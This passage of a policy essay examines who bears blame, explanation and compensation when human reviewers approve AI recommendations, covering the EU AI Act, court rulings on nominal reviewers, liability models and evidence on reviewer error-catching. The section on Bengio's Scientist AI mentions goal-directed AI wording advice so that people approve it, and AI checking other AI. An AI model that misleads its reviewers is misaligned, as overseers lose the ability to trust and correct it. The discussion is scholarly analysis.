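Luck also affects people who did nothing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, concludes that the parents may ask the driver what happened and what precautions he took, and that he has a duty to tell them.

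### Blame, explanation and compensation

In Kiener's view, someone owes an answer if they helped to cause a harm that they had a duty to guard against, even if they were not at fault. If they show that they took proper care, they avoid blame but still owe an explanation. Applied to AI, this view implies the opposite of a responsibility gap, because engineers, testers, regulators and users may all owe the victim an answer. One person's duty does not shrink because others share it.

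David Shoemaker disagrees that a faultless person has to answer. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgment, which the lorry driver's accident did not. Kiener's reply, which Baum and colleagues adopt, is that anyone with a duty to guard against a type of harm has an earlier opportunity to take precautions, even if they could not have foreseen the particular accident. That works for drivers, who can check their brakes before setting out, but it is doubtful for the benefits clerk, who could not have guarded against an error that nobody could see from the screen. The clerk is closer to a witness, and the family should still hear from the clerk because a description of the screen would show what the office had withheld.

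Königs separates the duty to compensate from blame and suggests that it may sometimes be fair to make people pay for harm even if they are not to blame for it. Matthias points out that society already uses taxes and insurance to cover some losses that are nobody's fault. A victim can therefore be compensated before anyone settles who was to blame, as under Britain's rule that the insurer of a self-driving car pays first.

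In the benefits case, the three would fall as follows:

| | What it depends on | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Having acted badly when one could have done better | The managers who withheld the files and made refusal difficult, and the developer if it hid a known flaw |
| Duty to explain | Having helped to cause a harm one had a duty to guard against | The office and the developer, with the clerk as a witness |
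| Duty to compensate | Having a fair reason to bear the cost, with or without fault | The office or its insurer |

It is fair for the office to pay compensation because it benefited from the faster decisions, could have changed the process and, unlike a clerk, can afford to replace a home. The lawyer with the invented citations, by contrast, deserves the blame, owes the client an explanation and should cover the cost of the useless brief.

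## What legal duties of human oversight do to accountability

Lawmakers have made human reviewers a standard part of AI regulation, even though a reviewer like the benefits clerk can tell the family only what was on the screen. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with similar but less specific rules. Such a rule helps reviewers if it makes organisations give them effective control, but it creates more nominal responsibility if an organisation can comply just by naming someone.

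### What the AI Act requires

The Act's first duty falls on the "provider", roughly the developer. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. It must also let them disregard or reverse the output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

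The design must also help overseers "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which the Act calls automation bias. The article specifically mentions systems that make recommendations, so it covers advisory AI. But awareness may not prevent over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reported that even physicians trained in AI literacy followed erroneous advice in one trial.

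Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents.

These duties cover much of the four-part test of effective control. Competence and training correspond to skill, and the power to override corresponds to authority. Article 14 only partly covers information, because it concerns understanding the system, not the individual case. A clerk could know that the system sometimes confuses people with similar names but have no file to check whether it has done so this time.

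Neither article mentions time. A company that gives its reviewers 84 seconds per case could cite a clause in Article 26 that preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A regulator could answer that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that speed, and that the necessary support includes enough time. The Commission must issue guidelines on both articles, which could settle the question.

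The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Article 12 requires these systems' logs to record who did the checking. Such a log would help an investigator find out how the check was done, but an employer looking for someone to blame could also use it to single out the two checkers.

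### Which systems the duties cover, and when

A developer cannot escape these duties by calling its system advisory. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's classification depends on what it is for, regardless of human involvement. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits, credit and jobs. A developer can claim an exemption if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. The clerk's system assesses individuals for fraud and leads the office to stop their payments, so it would probably count as high-risk.

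The draft also treats AI agents as a single system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing a decision into small steps that each look harmless.

Article 14 of the AI Act mostly does not cover pilots and drivers, the people in many of the best-known moral crumple zone cases. Aircraft and cars fall under their own safety laws, and the Act applies to them only in a few respects. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires regulators to take the Act's requirements into account when they write certain aviation rules, but Article 14 does not bind aircraft makers directly.

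The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to uses such as benefits and hiring from 2 August 2026. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The wording of the two articles has not changed.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppose a benefits office and a private insurer both install high-risk systems in 2027 and never change the design. The office has until August 2030, but the insurer may never have to meet either article's requirements. The developer can even keep selling the insurer's model to new customers, because the exemption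 depends on when the first unit went on the market.

The European Union also weakened a duty already in force, which required companies to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Until the high-risk duties begin, a reviewer in Europe can expect some training but has no right under the Act to the authority or support that Article 26 describes.

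### Courts that looked past a nominal human

Adding a human to a decision can reduce a company's duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, though not under the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

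The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a reason to put someone at the end of an automated process. If that person's approval counts as a human decision, the article no longer applies. European data protection authorities anticipated this and said in guidance that a token gesture was not enough and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision.

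The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

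The ruling moves legal responsibility from the person who delivers the refusal to the company that produced the score. That would help people like the American bankers who had to explain automated loan refusals. But the court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, and a high rate of agreement between a bank's decisions and the scores would not alone prove that the bank was rubber-stamping them.

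In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of Uber's staff in deactivating the accounts of several drivers after the company's software found signs of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases and that two of them had to agree before it removed a driver. The court was not persuaded that this review was more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had properly heard the drivers' side.

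Uber therefore had to prove that its reviewers had affected the decisions, not just that they existed. This is close to the four-part test, since the court considered what the reviewers knew and were able to judge. It also attributed the failure to Uber rather than to the employees who had signed off. Requiring two people to agree did not make the process adequate. This is a reason for caution about the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches, because two people who see the same inadequate evidence are likely to make the same mistake.

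The UK's version of the GDPR now includes a similar idea. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act does not mention the reviewer's time, information or authority, so the test's effect will depend largely on those regulations and on the courts.

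The same Act allows more automated decisions than the EU does. Companies can generally make such decisions if they tell the person affected, let that person comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Companies therefore have less need for a sham reviewer to get around a ban, but they could still use one to avoid providing these safeguards. The test of meaningful involvement is meant to prevent this.

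### Ben Green's objection

Laws that require better oversight assume that people can provide it. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they fail in two ways. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and often make the combined decision worse. Second, the requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can point to the human who was supposed to stop it.

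Green's first claim is too strong as a general rule, since a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists. But the physicians in the heart-sound trial did little better than guessing once the AI failed, even with more time and better evidence than many reviewers get. His claim holds best where reviewers cannot check a recommendation independently, or where the system is almost always right and reviewers' attention fades.

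The second claim is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected if they had been unable to promise human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the researcher Johannes Walter, who says that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it. That is one expert's impression, but there is a concrete example at Cigna, where state rules called for a doctor's review and, according to former employees, doctors signed files without opening them.

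Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it never relies on oversight alone. Developers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Article 14 describes oversight as a protection particularly against risks that remain after these other measures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes oversight as one layer of a larger system of risk management, because oversight cannot deal with every risk.

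They also divide oversight into layers. One person may correct individual outputs as they appear, while developers watch for errors across thousands of cases and compliance officers enforce the rules. Green's evidence mainly concerns the first layer, so it does not show that the other two cannot work.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act bind companies and public bodies, and the fines for breaking them fall on those organisations, not on the employee who approved the decision. This is also a reply to the charge that human oversight rules shift blame. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that regulators who require a task people cannot reliably perform are "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Under the Act, though, responsibility for that breach would fall mostly on the company that gave the reviewer an impossible task.

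Cigna's doctors allegedly reduced a legally required review of claims to a formality, but the requirement still gave members in California a basis for suing the company. Without it, they could hardly accuse Cigna of failing to review their claims properly. An oversight rule can therefore encourage sham reviews and still make it possible to hold the organisation to account for them.

But the reply applies only to responsibility under the Act. Nothing in Articles 14 or 26 prevents an employer from dismissing a reviewer or a prosecutor from charging one. The Act has no equivalent of the immunity that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives to a user-in-charge. Article 14 also lets a developer specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, instead of building them into the system. The deployer can then assign the work to a junior employee, who cannot delegate it further. Gaube and colleagues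 warn that poorly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

### Saying what the human is for

One problem is that lawmakers often require a human in the loop without saying why. The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price examine this in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) and identify nine roles that such a human can have. They also describe a trap in which policymakers list what people and machines are each good at, then assume that putting them together will combine their strengths, when it may combine their weaknesses.

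| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or adapt a decision to an unusual case |
| Resilience | Act as a backup when the system fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision acceptable |
| Dignitary | Spare people from having a machine alone decide about them |
| Accountability | Be someone who can be held liable or criticised |
| Stand-in | Represent human judgment or values, or show that something has been done |
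| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job that a machine might otherwise take |
| Interface | Help other people deal with the system |

Crootof and her colleagues advise lawmakers to state which role the human is meant to play and to provide what that role requires. A corrective reviewer needs the file and time to read it. Someone in an interface role may need patience and good explanations more than the power to override. Article 14 mostly describes corrective and resilience roles, because it aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The GDPR's right to human intervention has more to do with dignity and justification, because it lets people put their case to a person.

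Accountability is the only role in the table that someone can fill without time, skill or information, because a person can be blamed without having any of them. An organisation that needs a reviewer to correct errors, but names someone without the means to do so, has in effect created an accountability role and a moral crumple zone. This would be easier to see if organisations stated the reviewer's role, because a deployer that says its reviewers are there to catch errors can be asked how many they catch.

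A deployer is unlikely to write that it employs someone to take the blame. It will say that the person is there to correct errors, whether or not that is true. Roles can also conflict. Friction, for example, slows decisions and so conflicts with any demand for speed. And stating a role does not show how to perform it well. Htin suggests that a judge could enter reasons before seeing a risk score. Htin would also treat a system as defective if it lacks such friction and makes people complacent. But in the heart-sound trial, the physicians who had to judge first did no better than the others when the AI failed.

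### Four possible remedies

The first remedy is to judge compliance by testing whether oversight works. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked about their Article 26 duties tend to point to an organisation chart. Gaube and colleagues would instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A regulator could require overseers to catch a minimum share of deliberately planted errors.

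*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle these requirements. One reason is that small tests give imprecise results. If reviewers stop 40 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent. A larger test would narrow the range but take more of the reviewers' time. Planted errors also resemble failures that someone has already anticipated, and reviewers who know about the test may pay closer attention during it. The AI Act does not say what catch rate would be good enough. An employer could also use poor results to punish individual reviewers, which would defeat the purpose if the quota caused those results.

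Ben Green prefers a second remedy, which would make institutions justify using AI before they start. A government agency would have to show that an algorithm was appropriate for the decision and present evidence that the proposed oversight would work. The public could then review the justification and reject it. This moves the burden from the reviewer, who has to catch each error, to the managers who want to buy the system. In the benefits office, somebody would have had to explain in advance how a clerk could spot a mistaken identity from a name and an amount.

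The AI Act has a milder version of this. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and must describe their oversight measures. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire to help them do so. Deployers must notify a regulator of the result, but they do not need public approval. The main difficulty is that an institution that wants the system writes its own justification, and a standard questionnaire makes it easy to give generic answers. There may also be no good evidence of how reviewers perform with a new system until people have used it.

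Strict liability, the third remedy, would require a developer or deployer to compensate victims even if it had taken reasonable care. Victims would not need to work out which employee had made the mistake, and the company could not avoid paying by blaming one. Strict liability might also affect how much care developers take.

Htin objects that strict liability could act as a tax on innovation and discourage developers from publishing their models openly, since they would pay for misuse they could not control. Strict liability also fits poorly with systems that change after sale. These objections are stronger for developers than for deployers, who choose what to use the system for and how many cases each reviewer gets. If both are liable, the law must still specify how they share the cost.

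The EU's new product liability directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses. A family whose benefits were wrongly stopped would probably get nothing for the missing payments. Strict liability also would not prevent the benefits office from compensating the family and dismissing the clerk.

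Htin would keep negligence, where a company pays only if it was careless, but define more clearly what care requires. He starts from a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, in which someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that giving clerks access to the files would cost the benefits office €40,000 a year and prevent eight wrongful stoppages, each costing a family €15,000. The expected loss is €120,000, three times the cost of the precaution, so the office is negligent if it withholds the files. The clerk has no way to see the error, which makes B effectively infinite, so the clerk is not negligent.

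Htin would also presume developers negligent after an unexplained harm unless they showed they had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would help victims who cannot examine how the system works. But a developer could formally meet the standard while the reviewers still lacked the files, much as companies now satisfy Article 26 with an organisation chart.

The last remedy is to forbid employers to punish reviewers for rejecting a recommendation in good faith. Htin describes how social workers who use predictive algorithms are blamed for ignoring the data if they override the system and a tragedy follows, but are also blamed if they follow the system and it discriminates. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but rejecting a doubtful recommendation is not reporting a breach. And until December 2027 at the earliest, a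 company that gives its reviewers no authority is not breaking Article 26.

Refusals can do harm too, because a reviewer who rejects sound recommendations may delay treatment or let fraud continue. Employers therefore need a way to deal with bad judgment, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an employer is correcting poor work or punishing dissent. The protection would also do little if the quota stayed the same, because an employer could dismiss reviewers for working too slowly if they read every file, without mentioning their refusals.

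## Whether keeping AI advisory lowers risk or only moves the blame

If a benefits office lets an AI system stop payments by itself, every mistake the system makes does harm. If a clerk makes the final decision, a mistaken recommendation does harm only when the clerk accepts it, so the office can use a system it trusts less. The protection depends on how many mistakes the clerk stops, and an office that dismisses clerks for reading every file defeats the purpose of having them. It also depends on whether having a clerk there makes the developer less careful.

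### The case for AI that only advises

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build advanced AI that only advises. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a question-answering system called Scientist AI. They argue that to escape human control, an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only compute how probable an answer is.

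A doctor might ask an AI system whether a drug is likely to harm a patient. The system would average the predictions of all the theories that fit the evidence, giving more weight to the simpler ones and those that fit better. If two theories explained the data equally well and only one predicted harm, the doctor would see a probability that reflected both.

An AI system pursuing a particular outcome could word its advice so that people approved it, and reviewers are badly placed to handle this. Scientist AI would also remove that danger, because without goals it would have no reason to mislead anyone. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to check other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would do harm and block the action if that probability were too high. They say the checking system must be at least as capable as the one it checks, and many human reviewers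 already fall short of that standard.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" acknowledges that a user could turn Scientist AI, its proposed non-agentic system, into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and having other software carry out the answers. An employee who accepts every recommendation without reading it plays much the same role as that software.

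In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a formal version of the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe a training process that never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. To be dangerous, the trained system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce such a system. The proof does not cover honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse.

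Most reviewers have to deal with mistakes rather than deception. The system in the benefits office, for example, confused two people with the same name. Even if Scientist AI worked exactly as planned, somebody would still have to catch errors like this.

### The claim that it only moves the blame

If reviewers stop few errors, nearly the same harms occur as before, but a reviewer is now held responsible for them. Green made this objection to government policies on human oversight. *Unsafe at any AUC* extends it to much of the work on AI safety, including monitoring after release and tools for interpreting what a model does. It argues that many such approaches end up "laundering responsibility for safety" to front-line developers or to the product's users.

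A stronger claim is that keeping AI advisory makes harm more common. A developer that can blame a human reviewer for its system's errors may expect to pay for fewer of them, and so spend less on preventing them.

Both versions depend on the difference between formal and effective control, and a public dispute in November 2026 illustrates it. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Executives at Meta and OpenAI defended human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" without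 substantially changing what they build. The accusation comes from a competitor, so it is not evidence against them. But a company could keep its promise that people will make every decision and still not give them the time or information to decide well.

### A model of care and catching errors

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares legal rules by how well they encourage people to reduce accident losses, leaving aside legal costs and attitudes to risk. The model below borrows this approach, which is standard in economics. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real system.

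Suppose a developer spends x on care for each recommendation, and its system makes harmful errors at a rate of a/x, where a reflects how hard errors are to prevent. Doubling the spending therefore halves the errors. Each harm costs L, and the developer's liability share is s. The developer wants to minimise its total cost:

x + s·a·L/x

The developer's cost is lowest when one more euro of care saves one euro of liability. This happens at x = √(s·a·L), which gives an error rate of √(a/(sL)). If the developer's share falls from 1 to 1/4, the developer spends half as much on care and the error rate doubles.

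Suppose an AI system that acts directly makes harmful errors in 2 percent of cases, and its developer pays for all of them. When the developer sells it as an adviser instead, the developer's share of liability falls to a quarter and the error rate rises to 4 percent. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors, 2.8 percent of cases still end in harm, which is worse than before; if they catch 60 percent, 1.6 percent do, which is better. If the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the developer's liability share, s, and reviewers never reject good advice, advisory use lowers harm only when reviewers catch a fraction of errors greater than 1 − √s, which is half for a quarter share.

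This calculation assumes that the developer ignores the reviewers when deciding how much to spend on care. But the developer pays nothing for errors that reviewers catch. If it takes this into account, its expected liability falls to s·(1 − c)·a·L/x, so it spends even less on care. Reviewers must then catch more than 1 − s of the errors, which is three-quarters in this example.

| Catch rate | Harm if the developer ignores the reviewers | Harm if the developer counts on them |
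|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 4.0 percent | 4.0 percent |
| 30 percent | 2.8 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.6 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 75 percent | 1.0 percent | 2.0 percent |

Better reviewers reduce harm in both columns, but in the last column part of their effort saves the developer money instead of making anyone safer.

The doubling of errors depends on how well spending prevents them. If twice the spending cut errors by 75 percent, the same fall in liability would multiply errors by about 2.5. If twice the spending cut errors by only 29 percent, the fall in liability would multiply them by about 1.59.

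### Who pays for the rest of the harm

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the developer's share falls when the AI only advises. If that share stays the same, any reviewer who catches some errors and rejects no good advice makes people safer. In *Benavides*, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault, which gives a break-even catch rate of 42 percent in the simpler version of the model. But if the punitive damages survive the appeal, Tesla will owe nearly twice the victims' full compensation, as if its share were well above 100 percent.

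The developer of an AI system that acts directly does not always pay in full either. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* notes that liability loses some of its effect if victims might not sue or the company cannot afford to pay. If the developer would have paid for only half the harm anyway, a fall in its share to a quarter raises the break-even catch rate to 29 percent instead of 50 percent. Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. The AI Act's safety rules will apply whether an AI system advises or acts, and such rules could stop developers from reducing care as much as the model predicts.

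It also matters who takes over the developer's share. Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* sets out the usual economic argument that companies take appropriate care if they have to pay for all the harm they cause. If the deployer has to pay, it has a reason to buy a safer product.

Suppose each harm costs €10,000, of which the developer pays a quarter and the deployer pays the rest. Over 1,000 recommendations, the developer spends €100,000 on care, and its system makes 40 errors, which cost €400,000. If we ignore the effect of reviewers, spending another €100,000 would prevent 20 of those errors, saving the developer €50,000 in liability and the deployer €150,000. Both would gain if the deployer paid between €50,000 and €150,000 more for the safer version. The error rate would then return to 2 percent, even though the developer would still be legally responsible for only a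 quarter of the harm.

The benefits clerk cannot strike such a bargain, because the clerk did not choose the system and has no money to offer the developer. Dismissing the clerk also does nothing to compensate the family. Making the office pay can therefore keep up the pressure for a safer product, but that pressure eases if the clerk takes the blame instead. Even an office that pays in full will struggle to tell a safer product from a riskier one if nobody counts the errors.

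### Evidence on liability and care

A change in American aviation law shows that liability can affect how careful people are. From 1994, manufacturers of small aircraft no longer faced product liability claims over aircraft at least 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this cut-off to study how owners and pilots behaved when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. The end of the manufacturer's liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident.

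The manufacturers had built these aircraft decades earlier and no longer controlled them. Tabarrok explains in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that this made it possible to isolate the effect on the users. It also means the study cannot show whether manufacturers design less carefully when they pay for less of the harm, as the model assumes developers do.

Pilots and owners have a lot of control over whether an accident happens, so they can respond to a greater risk of loss by investing in safety. A clerk with no access to the files cannot respond that way. The result therefore supports placing liability on people with effective control, but it gives no reason to expect the same benefit when the people held liable have none.

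There seems to be no comparable study of AI developers. They may also be careful for reasons other than liability, such as fear of bad publicity or pressure from regulators. If those reasons matter more than lawsuits, the error rate would rise by less than the model predicts.

### How many errors reviewers catch

There is much more evidence about reviewers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the experiments mostly tested advisory AI.

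People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was the better of the two, but adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In two experiments that used the same interface, people working with an AI system were less accurate than the AI alone in one and more accurate in the other. The first task was judging whether hotel reviews were real or fake. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. The second task was identifying birds, where the AI alone again scored 73 percent, but people alone scored 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

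If so, reviewers will add less as AI improves. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has become much more capable since then. They also give little support to Bengio's hope that well-calibrated probabilities will help people, because showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results. However, the experiments measured overall performance, which usually counts rejecting good advice as at least as serious as accepting bad advice. A reviewer can lower average accuracy and still prevent the most harmful errors.

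*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often people catch an AI's errors. The study analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 80 percent of the time. But they had often already made the same mistake as the AI, so they had no reason to reject its answer. Together, the averages imply that people stopped roughly 45 percent of the AI's errors.

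In the model, a plausible catch rate of 45 percent lowers harm only if the developer's share of liability stays above about 30 percent. If the developer counts on the reviewers, that threshold rises to 55 percent.

Results also vary widely around the average. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists failed to prevent an error in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

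Physicians can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave it as their first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). Physicians who never saw the suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. Some cases mislead both people and AI, and a reviewer who finds the same cases hard gives little protection against errors in them.

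Deployers often send the hard cases to people, which makes deferring to the AI's advice riskier. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model got 76 of them wrong. When the model was wrong, participants who saw its outputs adopted its answer more than half the time.

### What makes reviewers better

Fairly small changes can help. In a simple sorting task reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and another, equivalently, that it was right 80 percent of the time. On the samples that showed whether people had followed the AI's bad advice, the first group made errors 13 percent of the time, the second 20 percent, and people who received no information 29 percent. Sorting samples of dark and light cells is very different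 from office work, but a warning takes almost no effort to add.

Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the experiments that Vaccaro's team had pooled. Where participants received explanations from the AI but were not told the right answer, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better, by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included no benefit. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback is also scarce at work. The benefits clerk hears about a wrongly stopped payment only if the family complains and somebody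 passes the complaint on.

The most encouraging result comes from a task in which reviewers could check the AI's evidence quickly. When a debt collector sues and the defendant does not respond, an American court can grant a default judgment, but only if the papers meet certain legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and quotes the relevant passage from the case file. They tested it with 66 law students, who did half of the case reviews with the assistant and half without.

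Students with the assistant were 6 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. They also did slightly better than the AI alone on most of the requirements, though that difference may be due to chance. Case files averaged about 55 pages, so finding a date took far longer than checking one that the assistant had quoted. The students had up to ten minutes for each case, but the court's attorneys spend about four. It is unknown whether the attorneys would catch as many mistakes in that time.

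In Los Angeles, the alternative to advisory AI was overworked staff without AI, not an AI system that acted by itself. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, including six that should have failed outright. Advisory AI can clearly improve on that and still be no safer than a well-made system that acts directly.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

The break-even catch rates above assume that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation. In the ten datasets, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it 34 percent of the time. This implies that participants rejected about 18 percent of all correct advice.

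Suppose reviewers do the same with the system that errs in 4 percent of cases, and also catch 60 percent of its errors. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 16 end in harm, four fewer than the 20 from the system that acts directly. But the reviewers also reject about 173 of the 960 good ones. If a harm costs €10,000, the advisory system is worthwhile only if each wrongful rejection costs less than about €230. People would probably reject less advice from a system that was right 96 percent of the time than from those in the datasets, which were right 77 percent of the time. Even so, when the AI is usually right, a few unnecessary rejections can outweigh four avoided harms.

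Clinicians who reject correct AI advice can miss a disease. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial mistakes after seeing the AI's recommendation but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When they rejected the AI's advice, only 33 of their 104 final diagnoses were right. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that examiners disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases.

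One way to reject less good advice is to have the person and the AI judge each case separately, and ask a second person to decide when they differ. Berger and colleagues found this more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4 percentage points overall, because people accepted more good advice. When the AI was wrong, however, this method gave the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than people who had seen the AI's advice. It suits tasks in which rejecting good advice is about as harmful as accepting bad advice. It could be worse than ordinary advice for an office that mainly wants to avoid making families homeless.

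### What a reviewer adds besides catching errors

A reviewer who catches few errors can still reduce harm, because approving cases by hand takes time. An AI system could stop 10,000 payments overnight, but a clerk who handles 300 cases a day would need more than six weeks. The first families to lose their payments would complain while most of the others were still being made.

Delay also makes a low catch rate more useful against a fault that keeps recurring. Suppose reviewers have an independent 5 percent chance of noticing each error it causes. After 45 errors, the probability that they have noticed at least one is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90 percent. If they report it to someone who can switch the system off, they prevent all the later errors as well. This fails if nothing on the screen reveals the fault, as in the benefits office, or if reviewers correct single cases without realising that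 the system is broken, as most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial did.

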